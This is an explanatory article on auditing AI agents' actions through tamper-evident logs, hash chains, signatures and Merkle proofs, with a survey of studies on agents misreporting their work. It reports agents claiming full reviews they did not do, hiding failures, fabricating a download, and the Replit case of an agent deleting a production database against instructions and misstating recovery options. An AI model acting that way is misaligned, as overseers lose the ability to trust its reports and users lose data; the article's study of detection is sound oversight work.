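# Verifying what AI agents did when legitimate states change often and quickly

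## What has to be verified, and why does constant change make it hard?

Verifying an AI agent's activity means using records and the systems it acted on to establish what the agent did and whether it had permission. The work borrows from the older fields of tamper-evident logging, distributed systems and digital forensics. An agent consists of an AI model and the program that runs it, and it acts through software tools over many steps. It might edit files, answer customers or reprice a shop's stock. The overseer is the person, organisation or other program that has to check the work.

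The program that runs the model is often called the harness. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) distinguishes it from the model, the environment in which the agent acts, and the person or institution that delegates authority. The harness handles credentials and retries failed tool calls, so when a customer pays twice or a log entry goes missing, the fault may lie there rather than in the model's choices.

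A state is the contents of a system at one moment, such as a file's text or an item's price. An event is an action or change that turns one state into the next. The step-by-step record of an agent's run is its trace. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) defines this record formally as a "trajectory". After t steps, the trajectory is the sequence (a₁, o₁), …, (aₜ, oₜ), where each a is an action the agent took and each o is the observation that came back. The sequence does not include the state. If an agent calls a pricing tool and receives the reply "completed", the trace contains the call and the reply, but not the price in the shop's database. Zhu and Cai similarly point out that, in the protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other, a completed status does not establish that the result is what the delegator wanted.

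A change is legitimate if the rules and approvals in force when it took effect allowed it. A false record is either fabricated, meaning it describes something that never happened, or tampered with, meaning it was true when made but became false through later editing, deletion or reordering.

### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash, or digest, is a short fingerprint of data. *Hash Functions*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that a hash algorithm maps a message of any length to a digest of fixed length. The common algorithm SHA-256 produces 256 bits whether the input is one price or a year of logs, and changing a single character gives a different digest.

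NIST expects an approved hash algorithm to make three things infeasible. The first is working back from a hash to an input that produces it. The second is finding another input with the same hash as a given one, which would let someone swap an edited log entry for the original without changing the hash. The third is finding any two inputs that share a hash, which would let a record's author prepare two versions in advance and later produce whichever suits them. Algorithms can lose these protections as attacks improve. For example, NIST deprecated the older SHA-1 in 2011 and barred it from digital signatures at the end of 2013.

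A hash is computed from bytes, regardless of what they mean. If one program writes a price as 16.5 and another writes it as 16.50, the hashes differ even though the price is the same. In *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) therefore treats converting data to one fixed format before hashing as a security step in its own right.

A digital signature shows which key holder approved a specific piece of data. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. According to NIST's glossary entry *digital signature*, a sound signature provides evidence of origin, evidence that the data has not changed, and non-repudiation, meaning that the signer cannot credibly deny having signed. But the signature identifies only the key, so if an agent's harness can access the manager's private key, a valid signature on an approval no longer shows whether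 the manager or the agent signed it.

Signatures also depend on their underlying mathematics. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and described no immediate threat to the public and no effect on NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). An overseer whose signed records must remain trustworthy for years has the same reason to move.

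### Why a known good copy stops working

Data that should rarely change is easy to check. An administrator stores the hash of an approved file, recomputes it every night and investigates any mismatch. This works because change is rare and therefore suspicious. But if an agent makes 5,000 price changes a day and all but one are legitimate, a comparison with the morning's copy can flag every change, and the illegitimate one looks like the rest. Updating the copy after each change removes the false alarms but also makes the check useless, because the copy then contains whatever the agent last wrote.

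Even fully current data may not show whether an agent's action was allowed. Suppose a shop's agent can price an item up to 10% below the manager's latest reference price. The reference is 20.00, so the lowest allowed price is 18.00. The manager then lowers the reference to 18.00, which lowers the limit to 16.20. At about the same time, the agent sets a price of 16.50, which is allowed only if the manager's change came first.

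| Order of events | Floor when the price took effect | Price of 16.50 | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager lowers the reference, then agent sets the price | 16.20 | 0.30 above the floor, within the rule | Reference 18.00, price 16.50 |
| Agent sets the price, then manager lowers the reference | 18.00 | 1.50 below the floor, a breach | Reference 18.00, price 16.50 |

The two histories end in the same state. The manager's later approval does not undo the breach, because legitimacy depends on the rules in force when the change took effect. A customer could have bought at 16.50 while the floor was still 18.00. A database that keeps only current values cannot distinguish the two cases, because it no longer holds the floor that applied when the price changed.

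He and Yu (2026) prove the general point in *The Cognitive Continuity Test*. Suppose two claimed changes lead to the same observed state, but policy allows only one of them. A test whose only input is the observed state will return each possible verdict with the same probability in both cases, so it can't accept the allowed change without being equally likely to accept the forbidden one. In He and Yu's example, the changes differ in whether an authorized or an excluded party submitted them; in the shop, they differ in the timing of the approval. The theorem shows that an overseer needs some further evidence, but not which evidence is enough.

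Measuring how much the state changed works little better than checking whether it changed at all, because legitimate changes can be large and invalid ones small. He and Yu generated synthetic records of changes to an agent's stored memory and beliefs, among them 240 legitimate and 240 invalid changes. A test based on similarity between the old and new states rejected 51 of the legitimate changes and accepted 144 of the invalid ones. He and Yu's full verifier, which also checks authority and supporting evidence, classified every record correctly. However, the labels came from the same specification that the verifier implements, and no real agent was involved, so the perfect score shows only that the program follows its rules.

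### Five separate questions

If the present state cannot settle the matter, the overseer has to turn to records of how it came about. Those records raise five questions, here in terms of the shop:

- Is the record unaltered? The entry for the 16.50 price should be the entry the logger originally wrote.
- Is it complete? The agent may also have set a price of 15.00 for forty seconds, with no entry at all.
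- Is it correctly ordered? The whole case depends on whether the approval came before the price.
- Is it true of the world? The shop's website may never have shown 16.50, whatever the log contains.
- Was the action authorized? The approval has to cover this item, at this price, at the moment the price took effect.

A record can pass one of these tests and fail the next. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a constructed case in which a firm's agent emails documents to outsiders, and a person must approve each recipient and attachment beforehand. The agent's log is signed, and each entry includes a hash of the one before it. The signatures and hashes all verify, so the log shows no sign of alteration. But it doesn't cover everything sent from the agent's account, because the firm's mail gateway shows four emails and the log has only three. The agent may have sent the fourth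 outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

Another email in the same case shows why checking that a record is accurate is separate from checking that the action was authorized. The agent's chat interface recorded a user's confirmation, and the gateway confirms that the email was sent, but the server that issues approvals has no approval for it. If that server's log is complete, the email broke the policy even though the agent's record of sending it was accurate.

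Zhao also proves a counterpart to He and Yu's theorem for records instead of states. If two possible histories would leave the same records, and a claim about the agent holds in only one of them, no sound rule can use those records to confirm or reject the claim. Better cryptography on the same entries does not help, because every existing signature remains valid when an action is omitted. Some systems explicitly list completeness as a non-goal, including the tamper-evident logging system for agents described in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026). *Auditable Agents* (2026) found that only two of the approaches it surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

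*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) distinguishes such claims by dividing each into six parts: the event, the property claimed, the mechanism supporting it, the assumptions it needs, its limitation, and the threat it addresses. For the manager's approval of the 18.00 reference, the event is the approval and the property is that someone recorded this decision. The mechanism might be a signed record whose hash the shop has published outside its own systems, a step called anchoring. The claim assumes that only the manager can use the signing key. Its limitation is that it doesn't establish whether the manager had authority to give the approval. The threat is a later attempt to deny or alter the approval.

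| Mechanism | What it supports | What it assumes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The stored record matches the one hashed earlier | A fixed format, and a record still available to check | Truth, intent, completeness |
| Signature | A particular key signed the record | The key belongs to the named party and is secure | The signer's honesty and authority |
| Anchor | The hash existed no later than the anchoring time | The anchor is independently verifiable | When the event happened, and in what order |
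| Recorded approval | Someone recorded a particular decision under a particular policy | Identity, scope, validity period and policy version are separately checkable | Whether the approver understood the consequences |
| Sequence numbers | The order the records declare | Controlled numbering with detectable gaps | Parallel events, real causes |
| Logger | The event passed through the logging path | Nothing can silently bypass the logger | Events that took another path |

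Hashes therefore help answer only the first question. Signatures add evidence of origin, but they help establish authorization only if the signer had the right to approve that price and the approval was still current. An approval can be "authentic yet stale", in the words of *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026). Neither hashes nor signatures establish completeness or truth.

Brömme expresses completeness as a ratio, C = M / N, where N is the number of events that should have produced a record and M is the number for which a validated record exists. If the shop's database counted 1,000 price updates and the log matches 997, C is 0.997 and three updates need explaining. N has to come from a source other than the log, because a count taken from the log would also leave out the missing events. A value of 1 shows only that every expected event has a record. Brömme's model is conceptual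 and not based on measurements, and it is useful mostly because applying it requires an auditor to write down the assumptions.

### Where false records come from

The agent is the most obvious possible source of a false report, since it is often both the component being checked and the one that reports. Brömme lists malicious objectives, misconfiguration, hallucination and defective tools among the causes of agent misconduct. Experiments show that the rate at which agents misreport varies widely by task.

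The operator, meaning the organisation that runs the agent, may have more to gain from a clean record than the agent does, and it usually holds the signing keys. Zhao's proofs therefore treat the agent and the team that runs it as a single audited party. They make the generous assumption that this party may omit actions from the record but never invents them. The impossibility results hold without this assumption, because a party that also invents entries is only harder to check. The assumption matters more when an auditor finds a violation based on the party's own entry, since that entry could be fabricated.

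An attacker can impersonate an agent, tamper with its records, or plant instructions in a document it reads. In the last case, the log may accurately record an action that nobody in the organisation wanted. Brömme treats attacks on the evidence system as a separate group, because whoever controls the logger or the anchoring keys can keep the benign records and drop the rest. That group includes attacks on any AI auditor, whose findings need checking like any other claim.

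Ordinary faults, such as stale data, can leave much the same evidence. If the manager had raised the reference from 18.00 to 20.00, an agent still using the old figure would have done the arithmetic correctly, set 16.50 and breached the new floor. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of change by moving a clinic session after the agent had seen its location and before it booked. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 bookings when the confirmation page showed nothing extra, in 2 of 16 with a reminder to check the source, and in 15 of 16 when the page displayed the new location. In an insurance task, the same model re-checked unprompted and succeeded ten times out of ten. An overseer who saw only the failed bookings could easily conclude that the agent had ignored an update it never received. Kadu and colleagues log separately whether the application served a page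 and whether the model received it, and they note that neither record shows the model understood it.

Retries cause a different problem, because a request that times out may already have taken effect, and sending it again repeats the action. Setting a price to 16.50 twice usually does no harm, but cutting a price of 18.00 by 6% twice lowers it to 16.92 and then to 15.90, below the floor. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran 25,930 simulated episodes with faults of this kind. Frontier models duplicated an action in 0.5% of episodes when only the acknowledgement was lost and they could look up what had happened. The duplication rate rose to 56% when the first request was still in transit, and to 74% when the network delivered a request twice. Across the study, agents reported success in 90% of the episodes that contained a duplicate, and an agent can make such a false report without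 intending to deceive.

Clock errors can also make a legitimate change look like a breach. If the approval system's clock runs three seconds fast, a price set two seconds after the approval appears in the combined log one second before it. Brömme calls the time written in a record "locally asserted" for this reason. Anchoring a record establishes only the latest time it could have been created, so it cannot show which of two records in the same hourly batch came first. Overseers therefore need ways to order records that do not rely on clocks alone.

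Because misconduct and accident can leave the same evidence, a simple pass or fail would force the overseer to guess. He and Yu return "invalid" only when evidence contradicts a change, and "indeterminate" when required evidence is missing. Zhao makes the same distinction using an email whose approval records were lost in a storage migration. The email may have been approved, so reporting a violation would be an error. If the shop loses its approval log for the minute in which the price changed, the overseer should report that nobody can determine whether the 16.50 price was valid, and name the record that would have settled it.

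## How often do agents misreport what they did?

An agent usually ends a run by writing a message describing what it did, and many people who delegate work read little else. Several research groups have compared these reports with other evidence. Their headline rates of false reporting range from about 10% to about 80%, mostly because each group uses a different denominator.

### OverclaimBench

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents accurately report how much they have read. In each of the five tasks in its benchmark, OverclaimBench, an agent reviews a set of files and writes a one-page brief. The tasks were a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of infrastructure settings (100), a go/no-go check on a software release (221), a check of mathematical proofs (240) and a planning brief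 drawn from a software team's backlog (519).

Nothing prevented the agents from finishing. The tools worked, and each set of files fitted within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of every proprietary model. The prompts included a request to explain the scope of the review and nothing that pressured the agents to exaggerate it. Eight proprietary models ran in their vendors' own command-line programs, and four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except for the three code reviews that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs.

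To measure coverage, Smyth and colleagues identified the lines in each file that appeared in no other file. They counted a file as touched if a tool call returned at least one of those lines to the agent. They included calls by subagents, the helper agents to which some models delegated reading, but did not count seeing only a file's name. This standard is generous, and in 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agents still saw less than half of the lines.

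Runs that touched every file needed no further judgment. For the others, a separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, received the agent's final message, any report it had saved, and the list of touched and untouched files. It did not see the trace. It sorted each run into one of three groups:

- Admission: the agent disclosed that its review was incomplete.
- Omission: the agent did not mention the gap, but did not claim a full review either.
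- Explicit overclaim: the agent claimed to have read everything.

Smyth and colleagues call omissions and explicit overclaims "misleading".

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%). Of those 774 runs, 409 were explicit overclaims, 213 were omissions and 152 were admissions. The overclaims and omissions were misleading, and together they made up 80.4% of the 774 runs and 54.6% of all 1,140.

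In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 accessed only one proof file but reported reading all 240 in full. Reports can also mislead by omission. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully stated that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" in the release check, but 85 of them never entered its context. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 once reported reading 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named 113 unread ones as the main gap in its review.

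| Model | Runs | Incomplete | Explicit overclaims | Omissions | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 60 | 35 | 5 | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 57 | 42 | 5 | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 82.7% |
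| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 40 | 22 | 12 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 67 | 42 | 15 | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 100 | 82 | 28 | 46 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 59 | 34 | 22 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100 | 78 | 44 | 31 | 96.2% |

The ranking depends on what counts as misreporting. Grok-4.6 made the fewest explicit false claims by a wide margin, but it did not mention the gap in 54 runs. Claude Opus 5 never did that, but it falsely claimed a full review 36 times.

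Smyth and colleagues collected eight verdicts from the judge on each incomplete run, and all eight agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most disagreements were over whether a run was an omission or an explicit overclaim, which does not affect the 80.4% figure. Consistent verdicts can still share an error, but the task was fairly easy, since the judge was told which files the agent had not touched.

The researchers had also planted between one and four defects in each task. Agents that explicitly overclaimed missed 58.2% of the defects (720 of 1,237), about 1.8 times the 32.4% (342 of 1,055) missed by agents that touched every file. The misses depended on what agents had read, not on the false claim itself. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had entered their context, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more defects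 (76.8%), partly because admissions were common in the proof task, where the defects were hard to spot. But users who read an admission know that somebody still has to check the remaining files, which they have no reason to suspect after reading an overclaim.

In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues required subagents in half the runs and prohibited them in the other half. Requiring subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but because fewer reviews were incomplete, the share of all reviews that were misleading fell from 46.0% to 30.5%.

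None of these figures is a general rate of misreporting by agents. The researchers developed the tasks mainly through trial runs with Claude Opus. They made the file sets large and complicated partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming.

### Other studies and their denominators

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks made impossible by obstacles such as a broken file reader or a nonexistent download. Since no agent could succeed, the researchers did not need to inspect the final state. They used a judge model to classify whether each agent's answer disclosed the problem. When the file reader was disabled, the models failed to disclose this in 62.5% of attempts on average, with rates from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2.

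Small changes to the obstacle greatly affected how often models hid a failure. GPT-5 always disclosed the failure when the file it had to download did not exist, but hid it in 72.5% of attempts when the file existed and the download tool was missing. In the nonexistent-file tasks, the models created a file themselves and passed it off as the download in 45.0% of attempts on average. When Guo and colleagues explicitly told three models not to guess and to report problems, the rate of concealment fell by 33 to 48 percentage points but remained at 25% or more for each model.

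In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' claims with the final state of the system they had acted on. In tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, 1,730 of 9,876 runs ended in the wrong state. In 616 of those failures (35.6% of failures and 6.2% of all runs), the agent claimed success in its closing message, for example by announcing a refund that the database did not contain. The share of failures in which the agent claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

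In AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, agents recorded success in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs (75.8%). The runs used older models such as GPT-4o. Advani excluded runs without a recorded status and two agent designs that always recorded success.

Advani also asked five models to identify the false claims in tau2-bench. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even with the full task specification. They tended to accept confident closing language as evidence of success. The judge in OverclaimBench had a list of untouched files to compare with the report, whereas Advani's judges had to work out for themselves whether the task had succeeded. The five models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better.

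Evidence from everyday use is more realistic but harder to turn into a rate. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 real coding sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. They found 16,118 episodes, and agents had misreported their own work in 22.58% of them. The share of sessions containing a false report could differ, because one session can contain several episodes and the search misses false reports that the developer believed or quietly fixed. Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes became less frequent per user message, but misreporting made up a growing share of them.

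Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 Reddit posts about agents. A model-based classifier found 6,623 failures described in 4,367 of the posts. In 679 of these failures, or 10.3%, the agent had misreported its actions. They used the posts to catalogue types of failure, not to estimate how common each one is. In their survey of 73 experienced users, how often users had experienced a type of failure did not correlate with how often it appeared on Reddit. Users tended to rate the failures they thought hardest to notice as the most serious, and misreported actions were among them. Complaints are therefore likely to miss many false reports.

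A report can also be accurate and still leave out most of the work. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) found that agents' final reports mentioned about one action in eleven across 5,851 coding sessions from a collection that Tang and colleagues also used. A summary should leave out most actions, so this figure does not measure how often reports are false.

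Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure false claims, using a model to decide whether the trace supported each one. They checked 99 of its decisions by hand and judged 63 of the claims unsupported, but the model had marked 37 of those 63 as supported, so they drew no conclusion about how often agents make false claims. They did find that the further a run departed from the agent's stated plan, the more the agent's report tended to resemble the plan instead of the actions, so a report that matches the plan is weak evidence that the agent followed it.

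| Study | What counts as misreporting | Rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Claiming a full review, or not disclosing a gap | 80.4% | 774 incomplete file reviews |
| Guo and colleagues | Not disclosing that a file could not be read | 62.5% | Attempts with the file reader disabled, averaged over 11 models |
| Advani, tau2-bench | Claiming success when the final state is wrong | 35.6% | 1,730 failed runs |
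| Advani, AppWorld | Recording success when the final state is wrong | 75.8% | 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status |
| Tang and colleagues | Misreporting the status of the agent's own work | 22.58% | 16,118 episodes in which developers pushed back |
| Mittal and colleagues | Reporting actions the agent did not take | 10.3% | 6,623 failures described on Reddit |

No row gives the chance that a randomly chosen agent report is false. The rates also cannot be averaged, because they count different things in different populations.

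### The Replit database deletion

A case from July 2025 shows why an overseer should distinguish what an agent did from what it says it did. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was using an agent from the coding service Replit. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), Lemkin said the agent had deleted a database despite instructions not to change any code without permission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the agent had deleted data from the live production database, and called this unacceptable.

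The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible. Lemkin later posted that the rollback had worked, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the option. Either way, a user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry adds that the agent reportedly produced fake data and fabricated test results.

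SFist (2025) described screenshots in which the agent said it had "panicked" and called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment". These words are evidence of what the agent wrote when Lemkin questioned it, but not of why it deleted the data. Whatever the agent said, an investigator would still need the commands, their times and the permissions in force. Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones, improving its rollback system and working on a planning-only mode.

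### False reports, intent and altered traces

Guo and colleagues call the behaviour they measured deception, but their definition does not involve motive. It uses a function Φ that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure, given a goal g and some evidence. Deception occurs when

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g),

where R is the final report and τ is the full history of the run. The inequality holds when the report indicates success and the history shows failure. It holds for a deliberate lie and for an honest mistake alike. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, use essentially the same comparison but describe the result as a mismatch, not as evidence of intentional deception. Smyth and colleagues' definition of overclaiming likewise requires no inference about intent.

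Guo and colleagues found runs in which the agent gave a specific figure after a search returned nothing. The agent had the empty result, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation, but the traces don't show why it gave the figure. Smyth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training may reward reports that look successful, because the people or programs grading them cannot always tell finished work from a convincing claim.

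They also saw signs of a more innocent error. When they gave a model a single defective proof to check, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form, approved the proof and reported having checked it line by line. The model may have reconstructed a familiar argument instead of checking the one in the file.

A false report is also different from an altered trace. OverclaimBench depends on an intact trace, the record of tool calls and their results that the test software captures. Suppose a shop's agent reports that it checked 500 prices, but its trace contains only 300 lookups. Comparing the two shows that the report is false. If someone later adds 200 invented lookups to the trace, it will match the report, and the comparison will no longer reveal the problem.

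The rates above therefore don't measure how often anyone alters a trace, though Smyth and colleagues note that agents falsified tool calls in some transcripts during a 2026 incident involving OpenAI. Advani's comparison with the final state is less vulnerable to altered traces because it uses evidence from outside the trace.

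## How does a log reveal that past entries were altered?

One way to catch an altered trace is to keep it in a tamper-evident log, which lets an overseer detect changes to past entries but cannot prevent them. Entries are only added to the log, even as the state it records changes freely.

An append-only history adds an entry for every price change, whereas an ordinary database overwrites the old price. Anyone can work out the current price by applying the entries in order. If the logger recorded a price of 16.50 as 15.60, it keeps the mistaken entry and adds a new one with the right figure and the reason for the correction. The shop's prices may change 5,000 times a day, but yesterday's entries should never change, so comparing them with a known good copy can again reveal alterations.

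Zoe Li (2026), in *Traceable World State*, applies this idea to robots, whose picture of their surroundings changes with every sensor reading. Each snapshot of the state has a revision number r, and an update u produces the next snapshot:

Sᵣ₊₁ = F(Sᵣ, u).

Every update records the revision it started from, and the program rejects the update if the state has changed since then. Because F always gives the same output for the same inputs, an overseer can replay the updates to recover the state at any revision. Li replayed 103 simulated runs of a humanoid robot and reached the exact final state every time. In the shop, a replay would recover the price floor that applied when the agent set the price to 16.50.

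### Hash chains

Nothing in an ordinary file stops someone from editing yesterday's entries, so the log needs a way to expose edits. The usual method is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before it. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing records of agent runs, traces the method to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping. For entry number i with contents eᵢ, the logger calculates

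hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ eᵢ),

where H is a hash algorithm such as SHA-256 and ‖ means joining pieces of data end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the logger uses a fixed starting value. In the prototype in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), that value is the word "GENESIS".

Suppose the agent changes a price four times while the price floor is 18.00, and the second price is below the floor. The hashes below are invented and have four characters instead of the 64 in a real SHA-256 hash.

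| Entry | Price | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.50 | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | 16.50 | a41c | 7be2 |
| 3 | 18.40 | 7be2 | c903 |
| 4 | 18.90 | c903 | 51fd |

Someone then hides the breach by changing the price in entry 2 to 18.00. A verifier such as the one in *AuditWeave* (2026), an evidence log for AI-assisted work, runs two checks on every entry. It recalculates the entry's hash and compares it with the stored one. It also compares the entry's "previous hash" with the hash of the preceding entry. Which check fails depends on how much of the log the person rewrote.

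| What the editor changed | Entry 2's own hash | Entry 3's link to entry 2 | Final hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price in entry 2 | Fails: the new contents give e07a, not 7be2 | Passes | 51fd |
| The price and own hash in entry 2 | Passes | Fails: entry 3 still contains 7be2 | 51fd |
| The price in entry 2 and every hash from there on | Passes | Passes | 2d96 |

In the second case, the edit was in entry 2 but the failure appears at entry 3, so an investigator should check the entries on both sides of a break. Deleting or reordering entries also leaves traces. The verifier in *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization system for agents, distinguishes gaps in the numbering from broken links and from entries whose contents no longer match their hash.

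No later entry contains the hash of entry 4, the last in the log, so an editor can change its 18.90, recalculate one hash and pass both checks. An editor can also delete entry 4 without recalculating any hashes. *BioFirewall* (2026) points out that every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a shortened log looks the same as one that was always short. To detect the deletion, a verifier needs the final hash and the number of entries from a source outside the log.

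An outside copy of the hash also exposes the complete rewrite in the table's last row. If the overseer saved entry 4's hash, 51fd, elsewhere on Monday, and the entry's hash is 2d96 on Tuesday, someone has changed the history. Without the saved value, the rewritten chain passes every test. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (2025) proves that two different logs can end in the same hash only if someone has found a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash. For logs of equal length, the proof starts at the end and works backwards. If the final hashes match and there is no collision, the inputs to those hashes match too, so the last entries and the hashes before them are identical. Repeating this step back to the first entry shows that the logs are identical. One saved 32-byte hash can therefore expose a change to any entry before it, however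 long the log is.

In the robot logs, the format used 1.72% more storage than plain records, and Li's verifier detected all 412 corruptions introduced. But Li notes that someone who can replace the whole log and every outside copy of its hashes can build a new chain that passes verification.

### Evolving keys

An overseer may not be able to collect hashes from a machine all the time. Between collections, the logger can give entries some protection by attaching a message authentication code (MAC) to each one, a value that only someone with a secret key can calculate. But the logging machine has to hold the key, so an attacker who takes over the machine can alter old entries and calculate new codes for them.

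Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey solved this problem by changing the key after every entry. They presented the method in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, then in a journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). Leaving out some details of encryption and setup, it works as follows:

1. The logging machine and a trusted computer elsewhere share a secret key, A₁.
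2. For entry j, the machine encrypts the contents and calculates a chained hash, Yⱼ, from the result and the previous chained hash.
3. It calculates the code Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ) and stores it with the entry.
4. It calculates the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and permanently erases Aⱼ.

Suppose an attacker takes over the machine just after it has written entry 3, when it holds only A₄. To change the price in entry 2, the attacker would need a new code made with A₂, but nobody can feasibly compute A₂ from A₄ because a sound hash cannot be reversed. The trusted computer still has A₁, so it can derive all the later keys and check every code. The attacker can delete entries 2 and 3 but cannot write replacements. The attacker cannot pass off the shortened log as complete either, because a properly finished log ends with a closing record, and writing one straight after entry 1 would also require A₂.

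The protection ends when the attacker takes over the machine. From entry 4 onwards, the attacker has a working key and can log anything. An attacker who takes over before the machine has replaced its current key can also forge the entry for that key. Schneier and Kelsey state that no security measure can protect what a compromised machine writes afterwards. Kelsey repeated the point in an email reproduced in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), saying that such logs work only if the machine records events truthfully when it writes them.

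This condition is harder to meet for an AI agent than for an ordinary server, because an agent may be able to read the logger's memory from its first step without breaking in. In that case, no entry predates the compromise. The logger and its key therefore need to be somewhere the agent cannot reach. *waxseal*, an open-source Python library that keeps hash-chained logs for agents, supports evolving keys. According to its documentation, users should store the first key on a different machine, and traces of an erased key may remain because Python cannot reliably wipe it from memory.

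Schneier and Kelsey intended their method for machines that are often offline. They point out that a machine with a reliable, fast connection to a trusted computer can send each entry there as it is created. This may be better for an agent that already runs on networked servers.

### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

Hash chains take longer to check as they grow. To connect an entry to the final hash, a verifier has to process every entry after it, which is about 5,000 entries on average for a randomly chosen entry in a log of 10,000. Li's program checked the entire chain before each addition, so building a 500-entry log took 52 seconds, although a single check of the finished log took 0.14 seconds.

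A Merkle tree arranges the hashes so that a verifier needs only a few of them. The logger hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains. That last hash is the root. For eight entries, the tree has this shape, with each name listing the entries underneath:

```
                   root
               /          \
          abcd              efgh
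         /    \            /    \
       ab      cd        ef      gh
      /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
     a    b  c    d    e    f  g    h
     1    2  3    4    5    6  7    8
```

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. It defines the hash of an entry as H(0 ‖ entry) and the hash of a pair of hashes as H(1 ‖ left ‖ right). The 0 and 1 distinguish the two kinds of input, so nobody can present a pair of hashes as an entry.

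An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose an overseer has the root and a copy of entry 2, the price of 16.50. The logger supplies three more hashes: a, cd and efgh. The overseer then calculates:

1. b = H(0 ‖ entry 2)
2. ab = H(1 ‖ a ‖ b)
3. abcd = H(1 ‖ ab ‖ cd)
4. root = H(1 ‖ abcd ‖ efgh)

If the result matches the root the overseer already had, entry 2 is in the log at that position. If someone had changed the price to 18.00 before building the tree, b and every hash calculated from it would be different. The overseer never sees the other seven entries, which is useful when they contain confidential data.

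Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the longest proof. A proof in a log of n entries needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ hashes (log₂ n rounded up). Since 10,000 is between 2¹³ (8,192) and 2¹⁴ (16,384), a proof in a log of 10,000 entries needs at most 14 hashes. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof is at most 14 × 32 = 448 bytes.

| Entries in the log | Hashes per inclusion proof, at most | Size with SHA-256 |
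|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 10,000 | 14 | 448 bytes |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 80,000,000 | 27 | 864 bytes |

### Consistency proofs

An inclusion proof ties an entry to one root, but the root changes whenever the log grows, so a different root is not in itself a sign of tampering. To tell growth from rewriting, the overseer needs a consistency proof, which shows that the new log begins with exactly the old entries, in the same order, and adds others only at the end.

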